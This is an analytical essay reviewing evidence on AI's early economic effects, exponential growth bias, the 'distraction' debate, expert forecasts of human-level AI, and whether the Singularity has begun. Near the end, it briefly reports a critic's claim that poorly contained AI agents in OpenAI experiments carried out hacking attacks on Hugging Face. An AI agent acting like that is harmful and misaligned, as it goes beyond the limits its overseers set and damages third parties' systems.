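Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 relative to older graduates or young people without a degree. They used data from the government's monthly household survey. If AI were shutting graduates out of work altogether, their unemployment should have jumped that summer, when a new class was looking for jobs. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one raised the graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase that summer. However, a graduate who settles for work in a café counts as employed, so AI could harm graduates' careers without raising their unemployment.

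Kaymak (2026) compared occupations in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* and reached a different result. Since late 2022, unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI, especially among the young, because people there were taking longer to find a new job, not because they were losing jobs faster. This agrees with the payroll data on hiring, but both studies have difficulty separating the effect of AI from other differences between office work and other work.

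The largest estimate of lost jobs relies on extrapolation. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes an analysis by researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US, who extended the growth of white-collar employment from 2005 to 2019. They found that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the trend implied. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers cautioned that interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring might explain part of the gap. The timing supports their caution, because the decline began only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have reorganized around it.

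There was no wave of AI layoffs in 2026 either. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expected the "low-hire, low-fire" job market to last another year. A review for Brookings called claims of harm to particular groups premature. That is a fair judgment about whether AI is the cause, but the evidence that young people in exposed occupations face weaker hiring is now hard to dismiss.

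### What building data centers adds to GDP

AI's effect on output so far comes mostly from spending on it. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to estimate what would have happened without the data-center boom. Spending on data centers and their equipment had reached about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend.

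Roughly one percentage point of that extra spending went on imported equipment, which adds to other countries' output. The boom had therefore raised US GDP by only about 0.3%. Including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices, GDP was about 0.6% higher and unemployment about 0.3 percentage points lower. The boom also pushed up interest rates, which discourages other investment. Over the previous year, construction of nonresidential buildings other than data centers and power facilities had fallen by 13%.

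These figures leave out any gain in productivity. Building a railroad adds to GDP even if no one ever uses it. Furman thought AI was beginning to raise productivity slightly but described the signs as "debatable and not large". The GDP estimate may be low because the Fed's model tends to show small responses and can understate effects, as Furman notes in *What If?*. The boom could also grow. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* gives a projection of $10.3 trillion in spending from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.6% of US GDP a year.

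### The search for productivity gains

US labor productivity has grown faster since late 2022 than before the pandemic, but AI's role in this is disputed. Cakir Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that a few industries accounted for most of the improvement. Industries that used more AI tended to improve faster, but this explained little of the national change. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, four Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) attributed the pickup mostly to causes that predate generative AI. In March 2026, however, aleximas argued in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that revised national data had begun to show gains from AI.

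Simple arithmetic shows why they can disagree. If one worker in ten saves an hour of an eight-hour day and uses it just as productively, national output rises by about 1.25%. Spread over three years, that adds about 0.4 percentage points to annual growth, which is well within the usual variation. A valuable gain could therefore go undetected in the growth figures for years.

Company executives also report gains, but *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that measured improvements at their firms were smaller than the executives perceived. Use of AI was widespread but shallow.

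### Why gains can arrive late

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, in large part because of information technology. Even then the change was easy to miss. Smith (2026) recalls in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* that the economist Paul Krugman predicted in 1998, with the boom well under way, that the internet would be no more important to the economy than the fax machine.

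The economic historian Paul David offered the standard explanation in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). American power stations began selling electricity in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Their share didn't pass half until around 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged over the next decade.

Part of the delay came from the buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. Owners who only replaced the engine with a large electric motor saved some fuel. They gained more when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines on one floor in the order of the work. It made little sense to tear down a factory that still ran well, so the change took decades.

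The productivity J-curve, which Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described in 2021, adds a measurement problem. Statistics understate productivity growth while firms reorganize around a new technology, then overstate it when the new methods raise output. Suppose a firm's 100 employees make 100 units a year. The firm assigns ten of them to redesign its work around the technology, and output falls to 90. Measured productivity drops by 10%, although the ten are building something valuable that the accounts leave out. When they return to their old jobs, the new methods raise output to 110. Measured productivity rises by 22% from its low point, but the firm is only 10% more productive than when it started.

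Humlum and Vestergaard saw the early part of a J-curve in Denmark, where employers were spending on training and oversight without any visible return. This is plausible, but a technology with small benefits would also produce flat statistics. The J-curve explanation can be tested only if its defenders say roughly when the gains should appear. Electrification is an imperfect guide to the length of the delay, because adopting a chatbot does not require a new building. According to Fortune (2025), Federal Reserve economists who compared generative AI with the light bulb and the dynamo expected a noteworthy contribution to productivity but a wide range of possible outcomes.

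### The developers who were slower with AI

Experiments can measure productivity directly, at least for narrow kinds of work. Between February and June 2025, METR asked experienced programmers to list tasks on open-source projects they knew well, then decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to save them time, and afterwards they still believed it had.

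METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in a February update that with AI, tasks now took 18% less time for the original group (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new group (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so the results don't rule out AI having no effect on task time in either group.

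The true gain was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Some programmers refused to take part at all, partly for the same reason and partly because pay had been cut from $150 to $50 an hour. Others ran several AI agents at once, so the hours they recorded for a single task were a poor measure of the time it took. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up and that this type of trial has become unreliable.

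Without such trials, researchers rely more on self-reports. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI had tripled their speed but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They estimated the increase in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, about when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown, and at 2 times for a year later. METR's staff, who knew about the gap between believed and measured effects, gave lower estimates than any other group.

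Counts of code are objective but do not measure value. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa infers from this, in one of METR's *Notes*, that productivity somewhat more than doubled. Another of the *Notes* reports that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified.

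### Twice as many software flaws

By mid-November 2026, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

Even if attackers exploit a steady share of flaws, the number they exploit grows with the total. If the total doubled to 100,000, a share of 1.4% would be 1,400 flaws, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025. Some attacks are discovered only months later, so the figure for 2026 may rise.

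Most of these flaws existed before anyone recorded them, so the count does not show that software became twice as dangerous. Attackers can no longer use a flaw once its maintainer has found and repaired it, provided that people install the repair. The effect on security therefore depends on whether people install repairs faster than attackers can exploit information about the flaws. AI has made flaws much easier to find, but testing and installing repairs still takes people's time, the kind of bottleneck that limits growth in economic models.

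### Electricity

The world's data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World, citing the International Energy Agency. That is less than 2% of global consumption. In November 2026 the agency projected that data centers' use would double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, and that AI facilities would account for about three quarters of the increase. The projection implies that total use will grow about 16% a year. The agency expected shortages of grid connections, chips and power equipment to limit growth, Asianet Newsable reported.

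This projection is hard to reconcile with the trend in computing capacity. At the seven-month doubling time that Epoch AI estimates, the world's AI computing capacity would grow 380-fold in five years. If AI facilities used 100 terawatt-hours in 2025, the agency's figures imply that they would use nearly 490 in 2030, about five times as much. To run 380 times the computing on five times the electricity, chips would have to become almost 80 times as efficient, which means doubling their efficiency about every ten months. The engineer Jonathan Koomey and colleagues found that the efficiency of computers doubled about every 19 months between 1946 and 2009. Either growth in AI computing will slow sharply before 2030, or the electricity projection is far too low.

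### Which effects keep pace

The table compares growth in the technology with growth in its effects.

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Models released since 2023 | 7-fold |
| World's AI computing capacity | Recent trend | 3.3-fold |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 2025 | almost 5-fold |
| Recorded software flaws | 2025 to 2026 | more than 2-fold |
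| Value of work, as AI users judge it | March 2025 to March 2026 | 1.5-fold |
| Data-center electricity | 2025 to 2030, projected | 1.16-fold |

Revenue comes closest to following the exponential. At about $30 billion a year at the end of 2025, it equaled less than 0.1% of US GDP, so it could grow very fast without noticeably affecting the rest of the economy. Three more years at the same rate would bring it to more than a tenth of GDP. Small effects today are therefore weak evidence that effects will remain small, though growth this fast cannot last many years. The number of software flaws found rose quickly because a program can search for them with little human help.

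The employment gap has grown much more slowly than the technology. It went from zero to 15% in the 32 months to July 2025, or five to six points a year, then grew by four more points in 11 months, a similar or slightly slower pace. METR's trend implies that the time horizon grew sixfold over those 11 months. If AI caused the whole gap, each doubling of the time horizon added between one and a half and two points. This resembles Vinge's logarithmic rule and counts against the near-term argument's premise that effects grow along with computing.

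Some effects would have been hard to foresee from any trend in computing. Firms hired fewer beginners, but even a forecaster who knew exactly how capable the models of 2026 would be could have expected them to lay off expensive senior staff instead. That forecaster would also have had little reason to predict that skilled programmers would at first work more slowly with AI, or that a historic investment boom would add so little to US output because most of the equipment came from abroad. Phones became more expensive because AI data centers were buying the memory chips. These outcomes depended on how employers hire, where factories are and which other products need the same parts.

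## Experiments and surveys: how people judge growth and divide their concern

People who call for attention to near-term effects assume that their audience doesn't see exponential change coming, which is why they tell stories about chessboards and Lake Michigan. They also assume that concern is limited, so that talk of a Singularity leaves less of it for present harms. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people judge growth, mostly with number series, debts and epidemics. Political scientists tested the second assumption in 2024.

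### One doubling in five

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how large an exponentially growing quantity will become. In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue rising series by intuition, some of them printed as numbers and some as graphs. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, summarize the result in a formula. If a quantity really multiplies by e^b at each step, people continue it as though it multiplied by

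α × e^(βb)

where α is 1 or slightly more and β is typically below 0.2. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, people in effect notice one doubling in five. They expect a quantity that doubles at every step to double over the next five steps, when it will grow 32-fold. As the paper's title indicates, a longer series didn't help.

*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* describes an experiment in which people made much smaller errors when they continued falling series instead of rising ones. About a quarter of those who saw the falling series as numbers gave the statistically correct answer. The price of a calculation may therefore be easier to extrapolate by intuition than the number of calculations a dollar buys, although both contain the same information.

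Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, treats the 1975 experiment as a case of flawed research that scientists cited more and more during the pandemic. A good deal of other work, including studies of household debt, now supports the existence of the bias.

### Furniture on installments

In 1983 interviewers for a national survey asked about 4,000 American household heads what they would pay in total for $1,000 worth of furniture bought in 12 monthly installments, and what interest rate those payments implied. The most common total was $1,200. The extra $200 is 20% of the price, but the true annual rate is about 35%, because the debt shrinks every month and the buyer owes only a little over half of the $1,000 on average. The most common estimate of the rate was 18%.

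In *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*, Stango and Zinman found that fewer than 1% of people gave an interest rate that matched the repayment total they had stated, and that more than 99% of the wrong answers were too low. Households with the smallest errors had two and a half times the income and five times the wealth of those with the largest. The quiz is an imperfect test of the bias because people also have to account for the debt shrinking as they repay it. Many may simply have repeated the rate on their credit card.

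Stango and Zinman's *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009) traces two common mistakes to the same bias: underestimating the interest rate on a loan and underestimating the future value of an investment. More biased households borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman controlled for many other household characteristics. They also benefited more from financial advice. These correlations don't prove that the bias caused the debts, but they suggest that it affects decisions people have strong reasons to get right.

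### Coronavirus cases in March 2020

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans from the second half of March 2020, when recorded coronavirus cases in the United States were doubling about every three days. In the first study, participants guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses rose almost in a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. They underestimated growth over the period by 45.7%, even though the news covered little besides the epidemic that week. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did.

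The other two studies tried to correct the error. In one, half the participants first read three sentences saying that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and that cases were doubling every three days. In the other, everyone learned the current number of cases and its doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days ahead. Half answered at once, while the others first estimated the number for four intermediate dates, three days apart, and gave final figures that were 173% higher. Both methods raised support for social distancing, although the statistical evidence for that was modest (P-values of about 0.02).

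The 15-day exercise also shows a limit of correcting the bias. Exponential growth bias explains why people are surprised when a trend continues, but it gives no reason to expect the trend to continue. The United States had about 200,000 recorded cases at the end of March. Five more doublings would have produced 6.4 million by mid-April, but only about 640,000 had been recorded by then, because distancing had slowed the spread and testing missed many infections. Someone who naively added the same number of cases every day would have come much closer than someone who had learned to think in doublings.

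### Growth rates, doubling times and charts

The wording of a growth rate greatly affects people's estimates. In an experiment described in *Intuition and exponential growth*, one group of about 115 people was told that cases in an epidemic grew by 26% a day, and another of about 110 that they doubled every three days, which is almost the same rate. The correct estimate for both groups was about a million cases.

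| What people learned | Median guess | Share of people showing the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 26% growth a day | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | 256,000 | 67% |

The true answer required ten doublings. The typical guess amounted to about four doublings in the first group and eight in the second. When growth was slower, the share of people showing the bias fell to 65% in the first group and 41% in the second.

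People can know about the bias and still show it. According to *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 83% of people who saw growth rates and 91% of those who saw doubling times expected others to underestimate the number of cases, yet they showed the bias themselves. Logarithmic charts can help. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 participants extended curves of an epidemic. They greatly underestimated growth on ordinary charts but came close to the correct value on logarithmic ones. However, *Is my visualization better than yours?* found that logarithmic charts are harder to read.

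### Do people underestimate AI trends?

Writers on AI cite the bias more often than they test it. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI may be another case of humanity "not understanding the exponential function". It then extrapolates from a seven-month doubling time to conclude that AI will be about 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030, though it warns that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. Correcting for the bias is not enough to justify that figure, because the trend would also have to last and "5,000 times more capable" would need a definite meaning.

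Forecasts offer a rough substitute for an experiment. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when an AI model would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The record for this 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so eight hours was 2.4 doublings away. If the 80% horizon doubles as fast as METR's 50% horizon, the trend since 2023 gives March 2027 and the slower trend since 2019 gives August 2027. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The public's date implies each doubling would take more than four years.

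The same people forecast the record for the end of 2026, and all three medians fell between 3 and 3.5 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos.

Exponential growth bias would produce this pattern, but other explanations fit too. Some respondents may have expected progress to slow, and many members of the public had probably never heard of a time horizon. People also don't always guess low. Respondents to the survey at the end of 2024 were about right on most benchmarks a year ahead, a period with few doublings to underestimate. Programmers in METR's early-2025 trial overestimated the time AI saved on their own tasks by an average of 40 percentage points.

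Even people who model accelerating progress can be surprised by it. In August 2026, the most aggressive forecast from the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by at least that much. Their mistake more likely came from their model's assumptions about how much research AI could do, since they can hardly have been assuming linear growth.

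### Five headlines about the end of the world

The distraction claim holds that talk of the Singularity or extinction draws concern away from present harms. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, put it this way: "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." *Big bang, low bar* disputes the editorial's dismissal of existential risk, but whether such talk lowers concern about present harms is an empirical question.

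Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 to test whether reading about AI's existential risks makes individuals less concerned about its immediate harms. They preregistered their hypotheses and recruited 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. Hoes and Gilardi took real news items and used ChatGPT to rewrite them all in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

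Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. People who had read headlines about existential risks rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. The last column gives P-values corrected for the large number of tests. By convention, a value below 0.05 indicates that a result is unlikely to be due to chance.

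| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If existential headlines distracted people, the changes should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, and the only one that clearly differs from zero is a rise. The fall of 0.42 in the second experiment just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It would have weakened the paper's conclusion if it had recurred, but the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Judging from the uncorrected P-values, the third experiment's results for likelihood and impact are hard to reconcile with a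 fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale.

That is good evidence against a simple form of the claim, in which reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about years of such coverage, because participants read five items and answered immediately. They also rated each harm separately, so they could give every harm a high score, while a person with one vote, or one hour to write to a legislator, has to choose between them.

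### Worry and attention

An older hypothesis in psychology, which climate change researchers have called the "finite pool of worry", predicts that concern about one danger falls when another becomes more pressing. For example, people would worry less about the environment during a recession. The pandemic was a severe test of this hypothesis. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and found little sign that their concern about climate change had fallen.

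In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*, Sisco and colleagues (2023) found evidence of a limit on people's attention but not on their worry. The distraction claim could therefore still be true despite the Hoes and Gilardi result, because someone can be just as worried about deepfakes as before and still spend less time reading about them.

The limits are plainer for institutions. A newspaper has a fixed number of front pages, a committee can hold only so many hearings a year, and a research council has a budget. A survey of individuals can't measure how any of these change. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's work and contrasts that work with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can leave out documented harms. According to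 *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of the British House of Lords had the same fear, calling apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and saying they must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, terrorist content and disinformation. The committee's warning shows that legislators take the claim seriously, but not that distraction has occurred.

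A fixed budget does not guarantee displacement either, because a dramatic new subject can bring more coverage to related ones. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 articles a year on AI risks, 90 of them about present harms. After a wave of interest in extinction, it runs 300, half of them about present harms. The share has fallen from 90% to 50%, but the number has risen from 90 to 150, so a critic citing the share and a defender citing the number would both be right. To determine whether talk of extinction displaced attention to present harms, a researcher would have to estimate how many articles, hearings or grants on those harms there would have been without it. Hoes described her finding modestly in a University of Zurich release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

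### What the public fears

People in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments worried more about AI's immediate harms than about existential ones, regardless of what they had read. They considered bias, misinformation and job losses more likely, and thought AI more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about the same, so they took the danger of a catastrophe seriously but doubted that it would happen.

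Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications groups, concluded that messages about extinction had not produced lasting public engagement. They blamed this partly on exponential growth bias and people's wish to avoid thinking about death. Concern rose more when messages dealt with employment, relationships and mental health. If they are right, there is another reason to doubt the distraction claim, since messages that hardly hold the public's attention can't draw much of it away from other issues.

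The Forecasting Research Institute's survey adds some detail on what people expect over the next 20 years:

| Share who expect that AI will | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a positive overall impact on the US | 42.0% | 57.5% | 69.8% |
| Make people better at solving problems | 48.6% | 72.7% | 69.8% |
| Make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 66.7% | 68.4% | 50.9% |

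The public is gloomier than the experts about AI but expects less of it. On a ten-level scale of a technology's importance, where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans a 10, the public's average forecast for AI by 2040 was 7.25 and the experts' was 8.06. Experts who expect a larger change can both hope for more and fear more from it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

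### When experts expect human-level AI

People who call the Singularity distant usually cite surveys of experts, although human-level AI and a Singularity are different things. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave even odds that machines would be able to do most jobs as well as a typical person by around 2040 to 2050, and expected superintelligence less than 30 years after that.

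*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest survey, which questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that, by 2047, machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* had put the date at 2060, so the forecast moved 13 years earlier in a little over a year, during which ChatGPT was released.

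Small changes in wording can matter more than that. Grace and colleagues asked other participants when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the answer was 2116, 69 years later than the answer for tasks. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation too, and the gap cannot reflect a considered view of the technology. AI Impacts also asked some people for the year in which a milestone would reach a given probability and others for its probability by a given year. It warned that such effects are large enough to make a reworded survey hard to compare with the original.

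The 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The headline date of 2050, or 2047 for superforecasters, is the median forecast assuming AGI arrives before 2100, to which the typical expert gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI is about 40% by 2050 and reaches 50% in the late 2050s. The question asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so respondents were forecasting other people's opinions.

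*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* criticizes another of the panel's questions, which offered several scenarios for AI progress, because the critic considered even the slowest one ambitious. The post cites an earlier case in which different wording changed a typical estimate of extinction risk by a factor of 750,000.

| Who answered | When | What they dated | Even odds by |
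|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (Müller and Bostrom) | 2012–2013 | Machines that can do most jobs | 2040–2050 |
| Researchers (AI Impacts) | 2022 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2060 |
| Researchers (Grace and colleagues) | 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| Researchers (Grace and colleagues) | 2023 | Machines able to do every occupation | 2116 |
| Experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
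| Six forecasters (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | AI that can replace all of a company's AI researchers | 2027 |

Forecasts in the broad surveys have stayed near the middle of the century since 2012, except on the question about occupations. That stability is not reassuring, because 2050 was almost 40 years away in 2012 and is 24 years away now. The smaller group's forecasts have changed faster. In August 2026 its most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave even odds of fully automated AI research before 2029. By November 10 all its members expected such automation in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down, and they put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported similar changes of mind among other experts that month.

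Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 arises because the groups were forecasting different events. A company could automate AI research well before machines outperformed professionals in every office job. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compared the definitions and noticed that the State of AI Report's own forecast of "AGI 2027" had none, which will make it hard to grade. Some of the remaining gap comes from timing, since the large panel answered five months before METR's report on Anthropic, which moved the AI Futures Project's dates more than any other evidence did.

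## Ethical and policy arguments: what deserves attention first

Experts disagree by decades about when AI will match people, but governments, journalists and researchers still have to choose what to work on this year. They need to consider whether anyone can reduce a danger and how long that would take, as well as when the danger might arrive. A danger 20 years away needs work now if the safeguards take 20 years to build. If nobody can do anything about a danger, it deserves little work even when it is only two years away.

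### How "if" turns into "then"

Well before the AI boom, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued forcefully for putting the present first. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticized writers on nanotechnology and human enhancement for treating possible futures as if they had already arrived. It is reasonable to say that if people could conquer aging, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. Nordmann objected to dropping the "if" but keeping the demand for action, so that anyone who doubts that research will conquer aging is already complicit in murder.

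Nordmann called ethical concern a scarce resource, which ethicists waste on incredible futures while real technologies are changing people's lives. In their experiments, Hoes and Gilardi did not find that reading about such futures reduced individual readers' concern about present technologies. But Nordmann was writing mainly about what scholars choose to study, and their time is limited.

Nordmann also blamed logarithmic charts. One of his examples came from the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces. Paralyzed patients could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, a minute in 2006. According to the minutes, they might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020, "assuming a similar rate of progress". Nordmann replied that no existing trend led from spelling by concentration to communicating thoughts.

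Both sides were partly right, since the technology proved feasible but advanced much more slowly than the extrapolation implied. Going from 2 to 40 bits in four years means doubling about every 11 months, and at that rate patients would have reached conversational speed around 2013. In 2023 two American teams reported in *Nature* that implants had let paralyzed people produce 62 and 78 words a minute, about half of conversational speed. Colorado and California both passed laws in 2024 on the privacy of brain data, which Nordmann had listed among the questions that depended on an unproven "if".

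Nordmann did accept some extrapolations. With global warming, he wrote, people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or highly plausible, then looked for ways to stop it. Nobody called for an ethics of life under water. This is a sensible standard, and AI comes much closer to meeting it than it did in 2007 because there are now measured trends to examine. Nordmann also criticized the philosopher Nick Bostrom for writing that anyone who assumes there will be no human-level AI by 2050 is making a big assumption. Bostrom's claim has held up better than the criticism, since the experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in 2026 gave AGI about a 40% chance by 2050.

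A year after *If and Then*, Nordmann accused believers in the Singularity of being carried away by extrapolation, in an essay for IEEE Spectrum. The usual reply is that an unlikely outcome can still deserve preparation. Homeowners insure against fires that will probably never happen, and cost-benefit analysis justifies precautions against any sufficiently harmful event. But insurers have records of past fires and know what repairs cost. For a Singularity, both the probability and the value of the precautions are guesses, so the reply justifies some preparation without showing how much.

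### Harms that can be measured

One advantage of working on present harms is that people can test whether the work succeeds. A city could help 1,000 randomly chosen small firms install security patches, compare the number of break-ins at those firms with the number at 1,000 others after a year, and then expand the program or drop it. Nobody can run such a trial of a defense against a machine that doesn't exist.

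Present harms are less certain than defenders of this view often claim. Large American employers have clearly hired fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI, but economists still dispute how much of the decline AI caused. A government that subsidized the hiring of graduates in response might be addressing the effects of interest rates rather than AI.

The current form of the near-term case doesn't depend on such certainty. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gave a keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, at a leading machine-learning conference in Seoul in July 2026. He argued that the view of AI as a "normal technology" is correct and useful unless there is a discontinuity (Narayanan, 2026). That view comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay he wrote with Sayash Kapoor, and it is a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation.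 It holds that people can and should remain in control of AI as a tool, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

The obvious candidate for a discontinuity is recursive self-improvement, and Narayanan told the audience why he was not worried about it. Commenting on Anthropic's chart of how far AI has automated the company's research, he argued that handing a task to AI is not the same as automating it, and that automating every task would still not automate the whole research process, let alone speed up progress. His precedent is software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they release software only moderately faster and it is unclear how much users have gained. He expects the same in other office work. AI will do any task that people understand well enough to specify, while people do the essential work in between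 that is hard to specify.

This is a good argument against inferring an explosion from the share of code that AI writes. It is weaker against METR's assessment of Anthropic, because that assessment measured how fast the models were improving.

A week or two after that assessment, Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, complained that almost every discussion of AI safety he came across was about whether self-improvement was near and whether to slow development to prevent it. He had grown skeptical that this was the right discussion, and with good reason, since many dangers don't require an explosion. A model that can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon is equally dangerous whether it arrives after a sudden leap or five years of steady progress. Slower progress gives people more time to prepare, but that helps only if they use it.

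Some critics think the pursuit of superintelligence is already causing harm. *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* argues that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do along the way. Its example is a series of hacking attacks on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It blames the attacks on reckless OpenAI experiments with poorly contained agents. The incident is a strong reason for tighter supervision, but it is weaker evidence that belief in such a race caused the recklessness, since ordinary commercial competition also makes companies careless.

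### Has the Singularity begun?

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told economists, bankers and policymakers at the IMF's meeting in Bangkok on October 17 that the year had brought convincing evidence that the Singularity had begun (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*). If he is right, the premise that the Singularity is remote is already false. In a later issue of his newsletter, *Import AI 480*, Clark defines the Singularity as the period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of the results.

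Most of his evidence concerned AI's ability to do science. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, had risen from 8% in January 2025 to 67.7%. On FrontierMath it had risen from 2% to 94% in about two years. Clark also described how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. It at first scored in the high eighties but repeatedly flagged some of the official answers as wrong. The physicists checked their calculations, found subtle errors in several of them, and raised its score to 49 out of 50.

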